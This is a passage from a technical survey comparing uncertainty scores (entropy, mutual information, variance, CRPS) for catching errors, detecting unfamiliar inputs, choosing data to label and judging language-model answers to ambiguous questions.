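| expected entropy | 90.11% |
| predictive entropy | 90.23% |
| average cross-entropy over pairs of passes | 90.30% |

The scores for total uncertainty did best, as the theory predicts, but predictive entropy beat mutual information by only 0.16 percentage points, and repeated runs varied by about 0.05 points. Any of the scores gives most of the benefit, which fits the finding that the two parts of predictive entropy rank familiar images similarly.

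Belaid and colleagues tested the scores on 99 small tabular datasets rather than on images. Their method learns to judge whether two examples belong to the same class. It then compares a new input with every training example, and each comparison supplies a prediction. They measured success with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. The median gamma was 0.23 with single decision trees, and the mean was 0.56 with the pairwise method built on the same trees. If there are no ties, gamma equals twice the AUROC minus one, so these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.78. Variance-based scores matched or beat entropy-based ones, but changing the method affected the results far more than changing the score.

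### Checking and rescaling a predictive variance

In regression, predictive variance is the matching score for squared error. If the passes describe the outcome correctly, the expected squared error of the average prediction μ̄ equals the predictive variance v. We can therefore test the size of the score as well as how it ranks inputs.

A single squared error gives little information about the variance at that input. An engineer therefore sorts held-out examples by predictive variance, divides them into groups, and compares each group's average variance with its average squared error. The engineer can also check *interval coverage*. If the predictive distribution is roughly Gaussian, the interval μ̄ ± 1.96√v should contain about 95% of the outcomes.

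If the variances are all too small or too large by the same factor, multiplying them by a constant c repairs them. The value of c that minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood on n held-out examples is

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\bar\mu_i)^2}{v_i}$$

A value of 4 means that squared errors are on average four times as large as predicted, so every interval should be twice as wide. A correction of this kind restored the collapsed variances in Jordahn and colleagues' experiments. The held-out examples must be new to the network, because memorisation would hide its errors.

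A single factor is not always enough. The table shows two networks that predict the same variances on three equally large groups of inputs.

| Predictive variance | Squared error, network A | Squared error, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 | 36 | 90 |

The factor c is 4 for both networks. Assuming Gaussian errors, network A's intervals contain 67% of the outcomes before rescaling and 95% in every group afterwards. Network B's overall coverage also improves, from 79% to 93%, but checking each group shows that its rescaled intervals contain almost 100% of the outcomes in the first two groups and only 79% in the third, where the errors are largest.

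A useless score can also easily achieve the right overall coverage. An engineer could give every input the same variance, chosen so that 95% of held-out outcomes fall inside the interval, but the intervals would not help anyone decide which predictions to trust. Multiplying every score by the same number cannot improve a rejection curve, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A good predictive variance therefore has to pass both coverage and rejection tests.

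When the errors are far from Gaussian, the engineer can choose the multiplier from the coverage measured on held-out data. *Conformal prediction* builds on this idea to guarantee coverage for finite samples without assuming a shape for the distribution. Gillis and Trappenberg treat it as a complement to ensembles and Bayesian methods. The standard guarantee holds on average over inputs that resemble the held-out data, so it would not prevent network B's problem.

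Rescaling the total variance also does not show which part was wrong. It multiplies both the average noise variance and the between-pass variance by c, so their ratio stays the same even though the missing variance may belong entirely to one of them.

### Newer scores for regression errors

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* uses deep ensembles on a range of datasets to compare scores derived from several losses, including the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). The CRPS is the squared difference between the predicted cumulative probability and a step from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome, integrated over all values. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error. Unlike differential entropy, it is never negative, and it has the same unit as the target.

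The table gives the paper's *prediction–rejection ratio*, where lower is better. The two pairwise scores use the output of one pass as the prediction and the output of another as the truth, then average the loss over all pairs.

| Score | Prediction–rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| average noise variance | 0.357 |
| predictive variance | 0.327 |
| between-pass variance | 0.325 |
| pairwise KL divergence | 0.397 |
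| average log loss over pairs | 0.323 |
| average CRPS over pairs | 0.318 |

The standard deviation of each figure is 0.006 or 0.007, so the newer total scores are at best slightly better than predictive variance. Replacing the ensemble's mixture with one Gaussian and taking its differential entropy gives exactly the same result as predictive variance, because a Gaussian's entropy rises with its variance, so both scores produce the same ranking.

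Pairwise KL divergence did clearly worse, because dividing by the noise variance makes it low for very noisy inputs, where large errors are likely. Between-pass variance also leaves out the noise but did surprisingly well, perhaps because predictions varied most between passes on the noisiest inputs.

Goring and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty by the size of the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability. When two passes give well-separated predictions, this region leaves out the empty middle. A second version averages the size over all shares from 0 to 1. They tested both versions on artificial data with symmetric, skewed and multi-peaked noise, using ensembles of ten networks and repeating each experiment 20 times.

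The averaged size gave the best rejection curves in all three settings, ahead of variance and differential entropy. The size at a single share was no worse than the older scores and beat variance on the multi-peaked data. However, the networks predicted the most probable outcome rather than the mean, and the loss measured how much less probable their prediction was than the true peak. Unlike variance, a score based on where the probability concentrates suits that loss. The main results also relied on the true density, which is unknown for real data. The experiment is better evidence for matching the score to the loss than for replacing variance when the loss is squared error.

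In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) build a family of scores from *kernels*, functions that measure how similar two outcomes are. The choice of kernel controls how sensitive a score is to the tails of the distribution or to unfamiliar inputs. In experiments that included predicting whole maps and curves, they found that different kernels suit different tasks.

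### Unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on photographs of animals will still return an animal class for a photograph of a house number. A system can detect such out-of-distribution inputs by flagging every input whose score exceeds a threshold, such as a percentile of the validation scores. Researchers test this by mixing the original dataset's test set with a different dataset and computing the AUROC, which measures how well the score separates the two.

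In theory, mutual information seems better for spotting unfamiliar inputs, because predictive entropy is also high for familiar inputs that are ambiguous, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues warned against predictive entropy for this reason in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection* (2021). They said the usual benchmarks hide the problem because their images are carefully selected, and they built a set of ambiguous handwritten digits to show it.

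A benchmark can hide this. For example, suppose every pass gives one class a probability of 0.9 on clear familiar images and 0.5 on ambiguous familiar images, while four passes on each unfamiliar image give 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Images | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| clear, familiar | 0.325 | 0 |
| ambiguous, familiar | 0.693 | 0 |
| unfamiliar | 0.611 | 0.286 |

If all the familiar images are clear, both scores have an AUROC of 1. If 30% are ambiguous, the AUROC of predictive entropy drops to 0.7, while that of mutual information stays at 1.

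Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information was the best of three epistemic scores. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared three sources of passes. The table gives the AUROC for two sets of unfamiliar images, CIFAR-100 (small photographs of other objects) and house numbers. The score in the last column is the part of "one minus the top probability" that comes from disagreement.

| Unfamiliar images | Source of the passes | Mutual information | Summed between-pass variance | Top-class disagreement |
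|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MC dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| | ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| house numbers | MC dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| | ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| | Laplace | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

Top-class disagreement does worst because it misses differences in confidence between passes that favour the same class. The gap between mutual information and variance is small but consistent. The table contains only epistemic scores, so it does not show whether mutual information beats predictive entropy.

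Schweighofer and colleagues did include total and aleatoric scores, and these generally performed better than the epistemic scores. Across 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets, an epistemic score came first only once. Predictive entropy was one of the two best scores on average. The researchers suggest that the datasets may contain little noise, which agrees with the warning about selected images. Predictive entropy has an advantage when there are few ambiguous images to cause false alarms, because it also rises when the passes agree that an unfamiliar image could belong to several classes.

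Schweighofer and colleagues got a different result with images that were only slightly unfamiliar. They added noise, blur and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 photographs at five levels of severity. Epistemic scores detected the corruption better at the intermediate levels but not at the highest. They also found that many scores ranked familiar images similarly but ranked unfamiliar ones very differently. The choice of score therefore matters more for spotting unfamiliar inputs than for catching errors on familiar data.

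In regression, the epistemic scores were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* reports on ensembles that read a four-digit number from a picture of four handwritten digits and were then given pictures from other datasets. The AUROC for detecting the new pictures was 0.714 for the average noise variance, 0.777 for predictive variance, 0.820 for between-pass variance and 0.827 for pairwise KL divergence. The learned noise variance need not rise on unfamiliar inputs, so adding it to the score mostly obscures the disagreement between passes.

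Detection results can be misleading. Sale and colleagues report that mutual information distinguishes CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.2 with an AUROC of 0.998, even though the makers of CIFAR-10.2 tried to reproduce CIFAR-10. Images so similar should be hard to tell apart, so the ensemble probably reacted to some difference in how the two sets of files were prepared.

Grünefeld and colleagues object to the test itself because it assumes that epistemic uncertainty is high far from the training data, which Bayesian theory does not guarantee. If every model that fits the data extrapolates the same way, the correct epistemic uncertainty far from the data is low. They therefore compared their scores with results from long posterior sampling runs, on problems small enough to allow them. A good AUROC shows that a score detects unfamiliar inputs, which may be all the user needs, but it does not show that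 the score measures lack of knowledge.

### When the passes agree and are wrong

Suppose every pass gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. Predictive entropy and expected entropy are both 0.056 nats, mutual information and the between-pass variance are zero, and one minus the top probability is 0.01. A clear photograph of a cat that produces the same probabilities gets the same scores.

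A better formula cannot fix this, because any score computed from the passes alone, including a pairwise divergence or a Brier-based score, must give the same value to two inputs whose passes produce identical outputs. Running more passes helps only if some of the new ones disagree with the earlier ones.

Such agreement can come from overconfident extrapolation by ReLU networks, from adversarial attacks, or from a misleading cue that every ensemble member learns from the same training data, such as a background that always appears with one class.

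An equivalent failure occurs in regression when the passes predict nearly equal but wrong means and small noise variances. A scaling factor fitted to familiar held-out data does not help, because it reflects only the errors on that data.

Detecting such inputs requires information that the outputs of the passes don't contain. It can come from the network's internal activations, which the Mahalanobis score uses, or from a separate model that estimates how plausible the input is.

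### Choosing data to label

In active learning, a person labels the inputs with the highest scores, and the network trains again. Researchers judge the method by comparing the network's accuracy with that of a network trained on the same number of randomly chosen labelled inputs.

Ranking inputs by predictive entropy favours noisy ones. BALD avoids this by ranking them by mutual information. In the example with ambiguous images, predictive entropy would choose the familiar image on which every pass gives (0.5, 0.5) before the one on which the passes disagree. If the passes are right about the familiar image, both labels are equally likely, and the network learns nothing from having it labelled.

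Gal, Islam and Ghahramani brought this approach to image classifiers in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017), using MC dropout for the passes. Their work helped establish the view that epistemic scores are the right scores for choosing data to label, though newer results are more mixed.

Hofman and colleagues compared three epistemic scores on handwritten digits, clothing and several sets of medical images, again with dropout. Top-class disagreement led to the lowest error on all the datasets in their main results, ahead of mutual information and variance, although it did worst at spotting unfamiliar images. They explain that once the passes agree on the most probable class, this score doesn't select an image for labelling just to settle whether that class has a probability of 0.7 or 0.9. Such labels do little to reduce the number of wrong classifications.

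Schweighofer and colleagues compared epistemic scores with total and aleatoric ones, using ensembles of five networks. On handwritten digits, they started with 20 labelled images and added five per round. Mutual information was the best epistemic score, but predictive entropy did equally well and expected entropy nearly as well. Until the training set had about 100 images, choosing images at random worked better than using any of the scores, presumably because networks trained on so little data produced unreliable scores.

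On pictures of clothing, they started with 1,000 images and added 15 per round. Predictive entropy and expected entropy beat all the epistemic scores. Random choice did about as well as the epistemic scores until about 1,500 images and slightly better afterwards.

These results show that the argument for mutual information is a poor guide on clean data, but they don't refute it. The datasets have few truly random labels, so choosing images by predictive entropy rarely wastes a label on noise, and an ensemble of five gives only a rough estimate of mutual information. The scores also rate each image on its own, so a batch of 15 can contain near-duplicates. The argument should matter more where labels are often ambiguous, but neither experiment tested that directly.

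For regression, *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* reports each score's average rank among all the scores tested, with lower ranks being better. Most scores beat random choice, and the epistemic ones tended to do best. Pairwise KL divergence had an average rank of 13.9, predictive variance 16.7 and random choice 20.5. Differences of one or two ranks mean little, because several versions of between-pass variance had average ranks of 16.0 and 17.5 even though they differ only by a constant factor and so should choose the same inputs.

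Hofman and colleagues conclude that no single measure suits every task. Their proof covers only rejection, where the user's loss determines the ranking. For unfamiliar inputs and active learning, they rely on experiments and plausible explanations, and they call for more work on why some losses do better. Someone with a new task of either kind has to test several scores on their own data.

### Language models and questions with several answers

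The matching problem is harder for language models because a question can have more than one right answer. Researchers usually measure a model's uncertainty by having it answer the same question several times. Schweighofer and colleagues note that, because the models are so large, recent work has concentrated on the aleatoric part of the uncertainty for a single network. Repeated answers from one network all come from a single predictive distribution, so their spread estimates that network's own entropy and contains no mutual information.

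*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) shows that current estimators work well when each question has one answer but perform close to chance when questions are ambiguous. Earlier benchmarks mostly used unambiguous questions, so they did not reveal the problem.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives each a probability of one half, so its entropy is 0.693 nats. If only one answer is right, the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's is also 0.693 nats. If both are right and equally common, the divergence is zero. The entropy is the same in both cases, so it cannot indicate the error. Entropy works as an error score when every question has a single answer, because any spread in the model's distribution is then a mistake, but it is unreliable when questions are ambiguous.

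Testing this requires known answer probabilities. *Entropy Is Not Enough*, which appears to be another version of the same work, introduces two question-answering datasets with these probabilities. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes how one of them, MAQA*, was built. Its makers extract keywords from each question and count how often each valid answer appears alongside them in three large text collections. More frequent answers get higher probabilities.

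These counts have the advantage of not depending on any model, but they measure how often people write about an answer. A model that always answers "the Seine" when asked to name a river in France is never wrong, but it is badly overconfident compared with the text counts. A score that fails to predict the distance to such a distribution may still predict false answers, and many users only need it to do that.

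The type of ambiguity also affects how much the AUROC falls. *MAQA* (2024) compares questions that ask for several answers with questions from an older dataset, AmbigQA, whose wording can be read in more than one way. The AUROC fell much more for the questions with several answers. According to the paper, this is because most of the ambiguously worded questions still call for a single answer, and the models treat them as having only one.

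The combined score of Grünefeld and colleagues worked better on TruthfulQA, where plausible answers compete, than on the factual questions of TriviaQA, so conflict between answers seemed to help. This doesn't contradict Tomov and colleagues, because the competitor to the right answer on TruthfulQA is typically a popular misconception. The model's uncertainty is then a sign of possible error, which it isn't when several answers are right.

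Uncertainty scores can also miss errors when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, not whether they are correct. If a model has learned a false date and repeats it every time, its answers don't vary, so a consistency score will rate the date as reliable. Catching that error requires an outside source, such as a search or a reference text.
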